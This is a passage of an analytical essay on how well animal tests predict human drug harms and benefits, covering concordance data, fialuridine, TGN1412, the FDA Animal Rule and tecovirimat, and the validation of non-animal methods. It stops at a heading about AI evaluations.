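Bailey and Balls (2019) make this objection in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*. They point out that the study's ratios averaged 2.9 for toxic results and, when inverted, 1.5 to 1.6 for clean results. The study's own threshold for a diagnostic test was 10. Only two of its 36 ratios for toxic results reached that threshold, and none of those for clean results did.

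Bailey and Balls are right that the 86% mostly reflects how seldom the drugs caused harm in these trials. But a clean animal result still meant a fall in risk from 20% to 14%, which is modest but useful, so their conclusion that it gives "essentially no insight" into safety goes too far for these data. Monticello and colleagues also found that a clean result was more reassuring when it came from both test species. However, first trials usually give small doses to a few people, so some drugs counted as harmless may have injured patients later.

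Finding no harm in animals can be much stronger evidence of safety in people when researchers look for one particular effect at a high dose. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to recover electrically between beats, which can lead to a fatal arrhythmia. *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* reports a comparison of 114 drugs in dogs and people. At three times the human exposure, dogs showed the effect for only 17% of the drugs that caused it in people, so finding no effect in dogs was almost worthless as evidence of safety. At 30 times, they showed it for all of those drugs, but also for 42% of the drugs that did not cause it in people. In another comparison, using dogs and monkeys, the animals showed the effect at 30 times the human exposure for only 57% of the drugs that caused it in people.

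### Drugs that never reach people

A company usually abandons a drug that badly harms animals, so nobody learns whether it would have harmed people. Concordance studies can include only the drugs that survived this selection, a problem known as survivor bias.

The invented test of 1,000 chemicals in the first section shows how much this can matter. It flagged 160 of the 200 chemicals that poison people and 200 of the 800 that do not. If these were drugs and companies dropped three-quarters of the flagged ones at random, 730 would be left for people to take.

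| | All 1,000 drugs | The 730 that reach people |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 75% | 92% |
| Ratio for a toxic result | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Inverted ratio for a clean result | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of cleared drugs that harm people | 6% | 6% |

The animal test is the same in both columns, but among the survivors it seems to miss more of the harmful drugs, and its clean results seem less reassuring. Survivor bias may therefore partly explain why clean results perform poorly in the large databases. It also weakens Bailey and Balls's case for relying on likelihood ratios. They prefer these ratios because the ratios do not depend on how common harm is, but the ratios do depend on which drugs the companies dropped. The share of cleared drugs that harm people stays the same in this example, but real companies do not drop drugs at random. They are more likely to continue with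 a drug if its effects on animals look mild or manageable, which can distort that share as well.

Bailey and colleagues limited their sample to marketed drugs so that both animal and human data would exist. This reduced the problem of missing records but excluded drugs that never reached the market. Liu and Fan also included drugs still in development, which helps somewhat, but they too required each drug to have at least one recorded effect in people.

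Animal tests may also be part of the reason so few drugs harmed people in the trials that Monticello and colleagues studied. They attribute the low rate to earlier screening by computer, in cells and in live animals. Bailey and Balls argue that this screening, rather than the later animal tests, explains the low rate, but some of the screening was also animal testing. No existing data separate the effects of the two, and the direct way to do so would be to give people the drugs that had poisoned animals.

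The same selection hides good drugs that companies abandoned. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested that aspirin might never have passed animal tests.

### Fialuridine

In 1993, doctors gave 15 people with hepatitis B a new antiviral drug, fialuridine. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, a review of tests for liver damage, reports that mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had shown no liver injury at up to 1,000 times the human dose. The trial went well for eight weeks, but by the thirteenth week the investigators had stopped it because patients' livers were failing. Seven of the 15 developed liver failure. Five of them died, and two survived after liver transplants.

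Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have their own DNA, and the drug probably damages it. In people, a transporter protein in the mitochondrial membrane helps the drug get in. According to *An Engineered Protein-Based Building Block (Albumin Methacryloyl)*, rodents lack this transporter in their mitochondria. Peltz, Glenn and colleagues, in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, say only that the difference may explain why mice were unharmed. It does not explain why the drug also appeared safe in dogs and monkeys.

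The damage also took time to build up. Five participants who took the drug for less than four weeks showed no toxicity, so a shorter human trial could have missed the danger too. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, 94% of the animal effects that matched human ones appeared within a month. But if the drug could not get into the mitochondria of mice, neither longer dosing nor a larger safety factor would have helped much.

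Researchers have since developed tests that use human liver cells. Peltz, Glenn and colleagues gave fialuridine to mice whose livers contained human cells, and the mice developed acute liver failure. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* describes a human cell line that fialuridine also damaged, but only after two weeks of dosing. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what fialuridine did to people, and the results do not show how often such tests would catch an unknown danger or raise a false alarm.

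### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. It activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to their CD28 receptors. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received it at about the same time. Within 16 hours, all six were in intensive care with a cytokine storm, a massive release of the chemicals immune cells use to signal one another. All survived, some with permanent injuries.

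The developers had good reason to choose monkeys, because the outer part of CD28 is identical in people and the two monkey species they used, and the antibody binds to it about equally well in all three. According to *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster*, researchers had given monkeys doses of 5 to 50 milligrams per kilogram. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a five-hundredth of the highest monkey dose.

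After the trial, the British medicines regulator ruled out contamination. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* describes gene sequences from 25 monkeys that confirmed that monkey CD28 matches human CD28, which some people had doubted. Monkey T cells still did not respond to the antibody as human T cells did.

The likely explanation is a difference in which cells carry the receptor, CD28. Effector memory T cells, which develop after an infection and react quickly if it returns, keep CD28 in people but lose it as they mature in these monkeys. The antibody therefore could not activate, in the monkeys, the cells that caused most of the harm in the men. Laboratory rodents were no better a guide because, as *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains, they live in such clean conditions that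 they do not develop these cells at all.

The difference between species may be only part of the explanation. To activate T cells, the antibody also had to attach by its other end to receptors on neighbouring cells. *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody design, suggests that researchers underestimated this step.

Steel advised comparing animals and people at the steps where they are likely to differ. The developers of TGN1412 compared the receptor and correctly concluded that it matched, but they did not know they also needed to check which T cells carried it.

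The British government appointed a group of experts led by Gordon Duff, whose recommendations changed how researchers run first trials in people. The group advised researchers to dose volunteers one at a time, leaving time between doses to watch for reactions. It also advised them to compare the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people with the largest dose that had not harmed animals, and to start with the lower of the two. According to RAPS's *Benefit-Risk Management Principles and Practices*, the European Medicines Agency later issued guidance on reducing the risks of first trials and revised it in 2017. Waiting a day after the first man's dose would probably have spared the other five, though it would not have revealed why the monkeys were unharmed.

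## How are treatments approved when nobody may be exposed to the hazard?

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it normally has to show that the drug works in patients. Researchers cannot do this for an antidote to nerve gas, because they would have to poison people, and accidents and attacks rarely produce enough patients for a trial. In 2002 the FDA adopted the Animal Rule, which lets it approve such products based on evidence from animal studies. Regulators then rely on these studies, which toxicologists use to predict a drug's harms, to predict its benefits as well.

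### The Animal Rule

FDA's *New Drug and Biological Drug Products* (2002) limits the rule to products that treat or prevent serious conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. It must be unethical to expose volunteers to the substance, and field trials after an accident or attack must not have been feasible. FDA will then rely on animal studies if four conditions hold:

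1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents or reduces it.
2. The product works in more than one species that researchers expect to respond as people would. One species is enough if it is a well-studied model for predicting the human response.
3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, usually survival or the prevention of severe illness.
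4. Researchers know enough about how the product behaves in animals and in people to choose an effective human dose.

The first condition is stricter than the usual standard. A company with a successful human trial does not have to explain why its drug works. FDA pointed out that doctors used quinine and the first smallpox vaccine before anyone accepted the germ theory of disease. The agency requires a mechanism here because understanding it gives some assurance that an animal result will carry over to people.

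One commenter asked FDA to accept repeated studies in a single species. FDA replied that repeating a study shows whether a result is real, but testing a second species helps to show whether it is relevant to people. It acknowledged "countless examples" of treatments that worked in animals and failed in people. Even with a second species, researchers still need to know something about the human response before they can expect an animal to share it, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle.

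Companies must still show that the product is safe in people, which is usually possible because volunteers can take an antidote without the poison. A study like this can't show whether the antidote and the poison interact badly, and the FDA accepts that this information may be missing. Patients must receive a leaflet explaining that the evidence that the product works comes only from animals.

### From an animal's dose to a person's

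Volunteers also provide the measurements that researchers need to choose a dose. Researchers first find a dose d that protects infected or poisoned animals and measure the resulting concentration of the drug in the blood, Cₐ(d). They then look for a human dose D that produces at least the same concentration:

Cₕ(D) ≥ Cₐ(d)

Tecovirimat, an antiviral drug for smallpox, is an example. *A Glance at the Development and Patent Literature of Tecovirimat* describes an experiment on monkeys infected with monkeypox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus. Three days after infection, researchers began giving them 3, 10, 30 or 100 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight once a day. The drug protected all the treated animals. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, the monkeys had about the same concentration of the drug in their blood as people taking 400 milligrams a day.

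Scaling by weight alone would have suggested 700 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. The review *Monkeypox* reports that doctors have used a higher dose, 600 milligrams twice a day. That daily total of 1,200 milligrams is three times the matching dose, which leaves some margin for error.

This method uses the drug's concentration in the blood as a surrogate endpoint. It assumes that a concentration that protects a monkey will also protect a person, although the drug may reach human tissues less easily or the disease may progress differently. It also relies on healthy volunteers, who may absorb the drug better than sick people do.

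FDA had used similar reasoning in August 2000, when it approved the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax. Levels of the drug in human blood were at least as high as those associated with better survival in animals exposed to anthrax spores. Doctors also knew that ciprofloxacin cured other bacterial infections in people, including pneumonia. FDA classes this as an approval based on a human surrogate marker, so it would not have needed the Animal Rule.

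### Eighteen approvals

FDA expected about one application under the Animal Rule every three years. FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Animal Rule Approvals* lists 18 approvals by October 2024, not counting later extensions to new age groups or forms of tecovirimat.

| Hazard | Products and year of approval |
|---|---|
| Soman, a nerve agent | Pyridostigmine (2003), extended-release pyridostigmine (2024) |
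| Cyanide | Hydroxocobalamin (2006) |
| Plague | Levofloxacin (2012), ciprofloxacin (2015), moxifloxacin (2015) |
| Anthrax | Raxibacumab (2012), Anthrasil (2015), BioThrax vaccine (2015), obiltoxaximab (2016), Cyfendus vaccine (2023) |
| Botulism | Botulism antitoxin (2013) |
| Radiation | Filgrastim (2015), pegfilgrastim (2015), sargramostim (2018), romiplostim (2021) |
| Smallpox | Tecovirimat (2018), brincidofovir (2021) |

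Animal studies were the main evidence of efficacy for all of these uses, but FDA often had relevant human evidence too. The three plague drugs are antibiotics that doctors already prescribed for other infections, and the four radiation drugs were already on the market. Tecovirimat was a new drug with no such record in patients, so its approval depended more heavily on animal studies.

### Tecovirimat

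Smallpox no longer occurs, but governments worry that someone could use the virus as a weapon. The smallpox drug tecovirimat blocks a protein that the virus and its relatives need to spread through the body, so researchers could test it on monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus. According to *From neglected to notoriety*, the evidence for approval included four studies of otherwise lethal infections in monkeys, along with safety data from 359 healthy adults.

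The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports results for monkeys that researchers infected through a vein. All the untreated monkeys died. Survival was 83% when treatment began four days after infection and 50% when it began six days after.

The FDA approved the drug only for smallpox. European regulators also approved it for mpox, the disease that monkeypox virus causes in people. Mpox spread around the world in 2022, which let researchers compare the drug with a placebo in patients.

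The PALM007 trial, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tested the drug against clade I of the virus, the branch that tends to cause more severe disease. Its patients were adults and children in hospital, according to CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*. The STOMP trial tested the drug against clade II, the branch behind the 2022 outbreak, in adults at 49 sites in seven countries. In both trials, patients took the drug or a placebo for 14 days, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The figures come from *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2025) and *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

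| | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomly assigned | 597 | 412 |
| Patients in the main analysis | 597 | 336 |
| Main outcome | Days until lesions resolved | Time until clinical resolution |
| Result with tecovirimat | Median of 7 days | 83% resolved by day 29 |
| Result with placebo | Median of 8 days | 84% resolved by day 29 |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.31) | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.31) |

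A hazard ratio above 1 means that patients recovered faster with the drug. Both intervals include 1, so neither trial found a clear benefit, though PALM007 could not exclude a modest one. The drug also did not reduce severe pain in STOMP. CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes* reports that by day 15, tests no longer detected the virus in 82% of patients on the drug and 80% on placebo.

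Two more placebo-controlled trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also found no benefit, according to *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*. In March 2026, EMA advised against using the drug for mpox, and EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA* records that the European Commission withdrew the authorisation for that use in May.

### Did the monkeys mislead?

When regulators approved tecovirimat for smallpox, they had to extrapolate from monkeys to people and from one virus to another. The mpox trials required only the first step, because the monkeys and the patients had the same disease. The drug's failure in those trials may still be weaker evidence against the animal model than it seems, because the monkeys and the patients differed in other ways, perhaps most importantly in how soon they received treatment.

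Patients in the trials began treatment an average of six to nine days after their symptoms started, when most already had active lesions. EMA considers it plausible that this was too late. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 32 monkeys in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*. They infected all of them through a vein, left eight untreated, and began treating the others in groups of eight on day 2, 5 or 9. Lesions usually appeared around day 5, and in untreated animals the virus in the blood peaked on day 9.

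Only two of the eight monkeys treated from day 2 developed lesions that progressed beyond the earliest stage. In monkeys treated from day 5, the total burden of such lesions over the study was about 35 times lower than in untreated monkeys. Treatment from day 9 made no significant difference. The lesion burden was about six times lower, but that could be chance in groups of eight, and the amount of virus in the blood barely changed.

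SIGA Technologies, which makes tecovirimat, paid for this study, and its employees helped design it and analyse the data. The staff who counted lesions also knew which animals had received the drug. That could have biased the counts, but it is less likely to explain the large differences in the blood tests.

The human evidence on timing is weaker. In PALM007, the hazard ratio was 1.16 (0.98 to 1.37) for patients who started treatment within seven days of first symptoms and 1.00 (0.71 to 1.40) for those who started later. This fits the monkey results but is also compatible with no effect of timing. According to NEJM Clinician, a quarter of STOMP patients had had symptoms for five days or less. Even some of these patients may have started too late, since Rössler and colleagues estimate that in monkeys the drug stops being useful less than four days after lesions appear.

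If they are right, the animal model still holds but the drug is less useful than it seemed. *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat* says the drug's developers intended it for people who already had symptoms of smallpox. A drug that works only before the rash or shortly after it appears would mainly help people who knew they had been exposed or were diagnosed very quickly.

The human trials also differed from the original monkey studies in measuring how quickly patients recovered rather than survival. In the 2026 monkey study, early treatment prevented most lesions, but treatment did not affect when lesions healed in any group. Healing time may therefore be a poor surrogate for the drug's effect on the virus, but that doesn't explain why patients on the drug cleared the virus no faster than those on placebo. Late treatment could explain both results.

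Neither PALM007 nor STOMP could show whether the drug saves lives. Only about ten PALM007 patients (1.7%) died, so the trial would probably have missed even a halving of the death rate. STOMP placed people with severe mpox, or at high risk of it, in a separate group where everyone received the drug. This was a reasonable way to protect them, but it left the patients most like the monkeys out of the comparison with placebo.

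The low death rate matters because, as a US government statement on the website of the patients' organisation EATG notes, smallpox is usually far more serious than mpox. But mild disease alone does not explain the failure, because early treatment still worked in the 2026 monkey study, where six of the eight untreated animals survived to the end. The review *Monkeypox Virus* tentatively interprets secondary analyses of the trials as evidence that tecovirimat may prevent severe illness. STOMP's published figures give little support for this, since about 7% of patients in each group switched to openly supplied tecovirimat because of worsening disease or severe pain.

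The route of infection complicates all these comparisons. An injection into a vein spreads the virus throughout the body quickly and at about the same pace in every animal. People usually catch mpox through the skin or the moist lining of the mouth, genitals or rectum, and often take longer to fall ill. Four days after infection in a monkey may correspond to a later day in a person, so researchers have to match the stage of the disease rather than the number of days since infection.

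Another review, *Mpox*, suggests that too little of the drug may have reached patients' blood and tissues in PALM007. Rössler and colleagues say that concentrations in healthy volunteers were at or above those active in animals. Both could be true if illness affects absorption, or if blood levels poorly predict levels in the skin.

The trials do show that success in monkeys treated early was not good evidence for treating people with established mpox. Survival in the monkeys fell when treatment started later, which was a reason for caution, but 50% survival after a six-day delay would still have led many doctors to expect some benefit. None of the four conditions in the 2002 rule covers how far the disease has progressed when treatment begins. It is still unknown whether the monkey results correctly predict the effect of early treatment in people. Rössler and colleagues proposed their explanation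 after seeing the human results, and they call for trials that start treatment earlier or soon after exposure.

EMA kept the authorisation for smallpox, reasoning that no human data exist for smallpox and that it differs from mpox as a disease and in the likely circumstances of treatment. This is defensible, but it means EMA treats mpox in monkeys as relevant to smallpox in people while doubting that mpox in people is a good guide to it. That makes sense only if the severity of the disease and the timing of treatment matter more than the difference between species.

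### Checks after approval

Under the Animal Rule, once it becomes feasible and ethical to study a product in people who have been exposed to the hazard, the company must do so. It must submit a plan for the study with its application. FDA can withdraw approval if the study fails to confirm the benefit or the company does not pursue the study diligently.

FDA did not expect these field studies to be feasible before an emergency. It recognised that companies might be unable to carry them out in time even during one, and it did not intend to make companies send investigators into contaminated areas. Nobody has been able to do a field study for smallpox, because there have been no cases. Field studies are more practical for treatments of cyanide poisoning, botulism and plague, because these also occur without an attack. FDA's list of approvals does not record which products have had a field study,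 so the rule's overall success rate cannot be calculated from it.

The mpox trials are the closest check on tecovirimat. Their results were negative, but FDA had never approved the drug for mpox, so it had no mpox approval to withdraw. The results are also only indirect evidence about how well the drug works against smallpox.

Recording only what happens to treated patients would have been much less informative. *Monkeypox* describes 25 people who took tecovirimat without a comparison group, 23 of whom had recovered fully by day 21. This is weak evidence that the drug worked, because 84% of STOMP's placebo patients had recovered by day 29. Mbrenga, Nakouné and colleagues (2022), in *Tecovirimat for Monkeypox in the Central African Republic under Expanded Access*, followed 14 patients who began treatment a median of 21 days after their symptoms started, when many might have been recovering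 anyway. Uncontrolled records can also make a drug look worse than it is. Yu (2024), in a report on wider American use, counted 40 deaths, but many of the sickest patients had severely weakened immune systems.

Researchers can also use mpox to check brincidofovir, the other smallpox drug that FDA approved under the rule. Brincidofovir is a modified form of cidofovir, which is active against mpox in animals, but Higashi-Kuwata, Kato and colleagues found no specific activity against the virus from either drug in cell cultures (*Tecovirimat is active against various MPXV strains*). Researchers in Africa are testing brincidofovir in patients in the MOSA trial, which had not reported results when *Evaluating the advancements and efficacies in pharmacological Mpox treatments* reviewed the evidence in 2025.

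## How is a replacement for an animal test validated?

Toxicologists want to replace many animal tests with tests on human cells, which spare the animals and avoid the differences between species. Regulators first want evidence that a replacement protects people at least as well. Developers usually provide it by running the new test on chemicals that others have already tested on animals, so the new surrogate has to agree with an older one, the animal test, which may be wrong.

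### The formal route

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes standard methods for testing chemicals. Its *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), usually called Guidance Document 34, explains how a new method can be added to them. The method must be reliable within and between laboratories, and it must be valid for a stated purpose (the OECD's term for this is "relevance").

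Developers first state what the test is for, which kinds of chemical it suits and how to turn a reading into a decision. They write a detailed protocol and show that it gives repeatable results in their own laboratory. Other laboratories then follow the same protocol, often bringing the total to three or four, which can expose a method that depends on one team's skill. These laboratories normally receive coded chemicals, so staff do not know which ones are toxic. The developers compare the results with reference data, and independent scientists review the study.

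Guidance Document 34 treats human data as the most relevant reference but warns that good human data are hard to get. Records of accidents and workplace exposures often lack accurate doses. Human data on harmless chemicals, which are needed to calculate how often a test wrongly identifies a chemical as harmful, are also scarce. When human data are insufficient, animal data may become the default reference. Yet regulators accept many older animal tests because of long use, without requiring formal validation by current criteria, so a new test can face stricter examination than the animal test it has to match.

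Recent guidance gives developers more flexibility in validating new tests. OECD's Guidance Document 34 already let them link a new test to either an existing test or effects in people. In the United States, ICCVAM is a committee of federal agencies that promotes alternatives to animal tests. Its *Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods Biennial Progress Report* describes updated guidance that is meant to reflect modern toxicity testing. The guidance puts less weight on agreement with animal results and more on whether a method suits its intended use and reflects human biology. OECD is revising Guidance Document 34 after 20 years of experience, according to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*.

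### When the reference standard is wrong

Suppose an animal test is right about people for 80% of chemicals. A perfect new test would disagree with it about the other 20%, so it would score only 80%. A new test that was right 90% of the time would score even less. If the two tests make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74

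A validation study might reject this test because its results agree with the animal test's only 74% of the time, although it is more accurate than the animal test. A test that was right only 80% of the time but made exactly the same mistakes as the animal test would score 100% for agreement.

Analysts could correct for this if they knew how often the animal test was right. Let q be that share and A the agreement between the two tests. The new test's true accuracy is then

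p = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With A = 0.74 and q = 0.8, this gives 0.9. But estimating q requires human data, and the formula fails if the errors are not independent.

Evidence suggests that errors in different animal tests often aren't independent. *The LLNA*, a review of a mouse test for skin allergy, reports that the mouse test and the main guinea pig tests each agreed with human data for 72% of chemicals. If their errors were independent, they would agree with each other about 60% of the time, but they agreed 89% of the time. Mice and guinea pigs may react alike to chemicals that affect people differently, or some of the human data may be wrong. The comparisons used different sets of chemicals, ranging in size from 57 to 97, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

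Random variation in the animal test also complicates validation. A test that was wrong 10% of the time purely by chance would agree with its own repeat only 82% of the time. Earlier analyses found that the mouse test's estimates of how strongly a chemical causes allergy varied a good deal. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) reports better repeatability for the simpler task of classifying chemicals. Its expert group found the mouse classifications highly repeatable, and those from human skin tests 90% to 100% repeatable. Most exceptions were borderline chemicals or cases where experts had overruled the rules. The group calls these findings preliminary because few chemicals had more than one result. It also excluded studies that failed its quality criteria, so routine tests may be less repeatable.

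### Skin allergy in mice and people

Some chemicals sensitise the skin, so that a person who touches them again develops an allergic rash. The harm is usually mild enough that researchers have deliberately tried to cause it by applying chemicals to volunteers' skin. Toxicologists can therefore compare both the mouse test and its replacements with results in people.

Even these human data needed a lot of work. The expert group collected 2,277 results, some from the 1950s. About 73% of the usable results could not show by themselves whether a chemical was a sensitiser, mainly because researchers usually tried only one dose, which was often too high or too low to be conclusive. The group could classify 66 of its 196 intended reference chemicals from human data: 55 sensitisers and 11 non-sensitisers.

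In the mouse test, the local lymph node assay, researchers apply a chemical to the ears and measure how fast immune cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. The replacement tests look at earlier steps towards an allergy. Casati, Asturiol and colleagues (2022), in *Standardisation and international adoption of defined approaches for skin sensitisation*, describe three of them:

- a chemical test of whether the substance binds to peptides, which are short pieces of protein
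- a test of whether it activates cells like those in the outer skin
- a test of whether it activates human immune cells that resemble the ones that alert the rest of the immune system

Laboratories run two of these tests and accept the answer if both agree. If they disagree, laboratories run the third and accept the majority result. The OECD adopted this "2 out of 3" rule in 2021. A result too close to the dividing line does not count, which left 34 of 168 chemicals without a clear answer.

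The table compares each method with the human classifications. It also includes Derek Nexus, a computer program that makes predictions from a chemical's structure.

| Method | Chemicals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | 56 | 94% | 22% |
| Peptide test alone | 65 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 out of 3, all results | 65 | 83% | 82% |
| 2 out of 3, clear results only | 55 | 89% | 88% |
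| Derek Nexus | 66 | 93% | 45% |

The mouse test detected nearly all the sensitisers but correctly identified only two of nine non-sensitisers (22%), while the combination identified nine of 11. Because these samples are very small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 3% to 60% for the mouse test and from 48% to 98% for the combination. The combination is probably better at recognising harmless chemicals, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

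OECD concludes that the combination performs as well as the mouse test or better. That judgement uses balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 58% for the mouse and 83% for the combination. A regulator may not want to give the two equal weight. Taking the figures at face value, an invented batch of 1,000 chemicals with 200 sensitisers would give these results:

| | Mouse test | 2 out of 3 |
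|---|---|---|
| Sensitisers missed | 12 | 34 |
| Harmless chemicals flagged | 624 | 144 |
| Share of cleared chemicals that are sensitisers | 6% | 5% |

With the combination, more sensitisers would reach the public because many more chemicals would pass, but any one chemical that passed would be slightly less likely to be a sensitiser. Manufacturers would also keep 480 harmless chemicals that the mouse test would have wrongly failed. I think most regulators would accept that exchange when the harm is a rash, but they might not when the harm kills people.

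Combining the three tests with the 2 out of 3 rule worked almost no better than using the peptide test alone when every result was counted and compared with human data. The rule detected 83% of the sensitisers. It would have detected about 90% if the tests made their errors independently, so they probably miss some of the same chemicals. The rule is more useful for chemicals that become sensitisers only after air or the body alters them. Among 29 of these, with unclear results left out and the mouse test as the reference, the peptide test detected 73% and the rule detected 83%.

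The choice of reference also changes which method looks best. Against the mouse results, Derek Nexus had a balanced accuracy of 81% and the combination 79%. Against the human results, Derek Nexus scored 69% and the combination 83%. Developers trained such programs partly on animal results, so the software may reproduce the animal tests' errors. The second comparison is uncertain because it included only 11 human non-sensitisers, but the problem would not have been visible in a study that used mouse data alone.

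Fat-soluble chemicals pose the same difficulty. The cell and peptide tests seemed to miss many more sensitisers among them, and Danish experts suggested that these chemicals dissolve too poorly in watery test fluids to reach the cells. But most of the chemicals that the cell tests missed poisoned the cells, so they must have reached them. Most of the mouse test's false alarms were also for fat-soluble chemicals, so the new tests may have been right about some of the chemicals they seemed to miss. The human data cover only 12 fat-soluble chemicals, too few to settle the question.

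European chemicals law had made non-animal methods the first choice for skin sensitisation by 2016, according to *Replacement of animal testing by integrated approaches to testing and assessment (IATA)*. But a yes-or-no answer on sensitisation is not enough to set a safe level of exposure. OECD (2025) describes a statistical model, added to the guideline, that combines several tests to estimate a starting dose for calculating that level.

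### The liver-chip study

For liver damage, the human reference comes from drugs that have already injured patients. In *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022) tested 27 drugs on 870 chips. Each chip is a small block of flexible plastic with two channels separated by a porous membrane. Human liver cells grow in one channel and supporting cells, including immune cells, grow in the other, while fluid flows past them.

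The group looked for the lowest concentration of each drug that damaged the cells or reduced their output of albumin, a protein the liver makes. They divided that concentration by the drug's concentration in patients' blood and called the drug toxic if the ratio fell below a cut-off. The staff who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know which drug was which.

The study's main results, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100%, come from the 18 of 27 drugs that the researchers tested on cells from two donors. The chip flagged 13 of the 15 toxic drugs and cleared all three harmless ones. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 62% to 96%. With only three harmless drugs in this group, the results are compatible with a true specificity as low as 29%.

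The choice of cut-off makes the figures even less certain. With a cut-off of 50, similar to one from earlier research, the chip detected 12 of the 15 toxic drugs, or 80%. The group then adjusted for the share of each drug that binds to proteins, and chose a new cut-off of 375 to detect as many toxic drugs as possible without false alarms. The adjustment is scientifically sound, since bound drug has little effect on cells. But a cut-off chosen to avoid false alarms in one set of drugs will produce a specificity of 100% in that set, so only tests on new drugs can show whether it works more widely.

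The sample is also small enough that one disputed drug noticeably affects the sensitivity. The study classes the antibiotic levofloxacin as toxic, and the chip did not detect its toxicity. But levofloxacin harms the livers of fewer than one patient in a million, and Ewart and colleagues suggest that the chip's result may be correct. Counting the drug as harmless would raise the sensitivity to 13 out of 14, or 93%.

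The choice of drugs also limits the conclusions. An industry consortium recommended most of them, which made it harder for the group to pick easy cases. But the toxic drugs had all reached people after animal tests. One was fialuridine, which four animal species had tolerated but the chip identified as toxic. The study therefore shows that the chip can detect some dangers that animal tests miss, but not whether it would detect those that animal tests already catch, because companies usually drop drugs that fail these tests. The results support adding the chip to animal tests, but not yet replacing them with it.

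The comparison with liver spheroids, small balls of human liver cells, is also unfair. Spheroids detected 47% of the toxic drugs, but the group had added to the set eight drugs that spheroids were known to predict poorly.

Ewart and colleagues write that a toxic result on the chip means a probability of about 87% that the drug will harm people. This confuses the chip's sensitivity, which is the share of toxic drugs it flags, with the chance that a flagged drug is toxic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drugs are toxic and that the chip's true specificity is 80%, which is consistent with these data. The chip would flag 87 toxic drugs and 180 harmless ones, so about a third of the flagged drugs would be toxic.

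Many of the researchers worked for Emulate, which makes the chip, although two outside toxicologists checked the data. The study also lacked the comparison of results between independent laboratories that Guidance Document 34 would require. In October 2026 the chip's FDA qualification (formal acceptance for a particular use) was still pending, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

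### FDA's plan to reduce animal testing

In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibodies. According to an FDA figure cited by Nexithon Technologies, a typical antibody programme uses 144 monkeys. At up to $50,000 each, the monkeys alone could cost $7.2 million.

A year into the FDA's plan to reduce animal testing, a group of experts judged that it had already made a difference, but that expanding it and getting other countries to agree remained difficult (RAPS, *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*). Agreement matters because a company that sells a drug worldwide may still have to test it on animals if one large market requires it.

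In September 2026, FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its drug regulations. The new term covers tests that use cells, organ chips, computer models or animals. The rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence.

Animal welfare groups welcomed the change. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) calls the new wording only a beginning and supports a further bill, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0. Around the start of October, Species Unite's *FDA Proposes Long-Awaited Drug Testing Update* said the bill was close to passing. Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the FDA takes new steps* argues that over 90% of drugs that seem successful in animals fail in human trials. That figure is weak evidence about safety tests, because many drugs fail for lack of benefit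 or for commercial reasons, and it doesn't show whether the alternatives would do better.

Others want to keep animal tests available. In August 2026, groups representing drug companies, regulatory specialists and animal laboratories asked FDA for flexibility over when cancer drugs need animal tests, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*. FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has said the agency still supports animal studies where appropriate.

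Along with the rule, FDA released a database of 25 examples of non-animal methods from its published drug reviews. Companies can use the examples to see what kind of evidence FDA has considered, but not to estimate how often such methods miss a dangerous drug. That would require following up the drugs that passed these tests.

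## What do AI evaluations measure in place of biological harm?

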